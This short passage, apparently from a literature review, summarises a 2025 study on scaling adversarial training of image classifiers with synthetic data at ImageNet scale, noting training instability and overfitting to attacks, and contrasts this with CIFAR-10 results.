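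Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* that earlier attempts to use generated images at ImageNet scale brought only limited improvements. When they scaled up both the data and the models, the training loss oscillated and the networks overfitted to the attacks. They propose changes to training to control this. So although more generated data seemed to remove robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, it doesn't do so everywhere.
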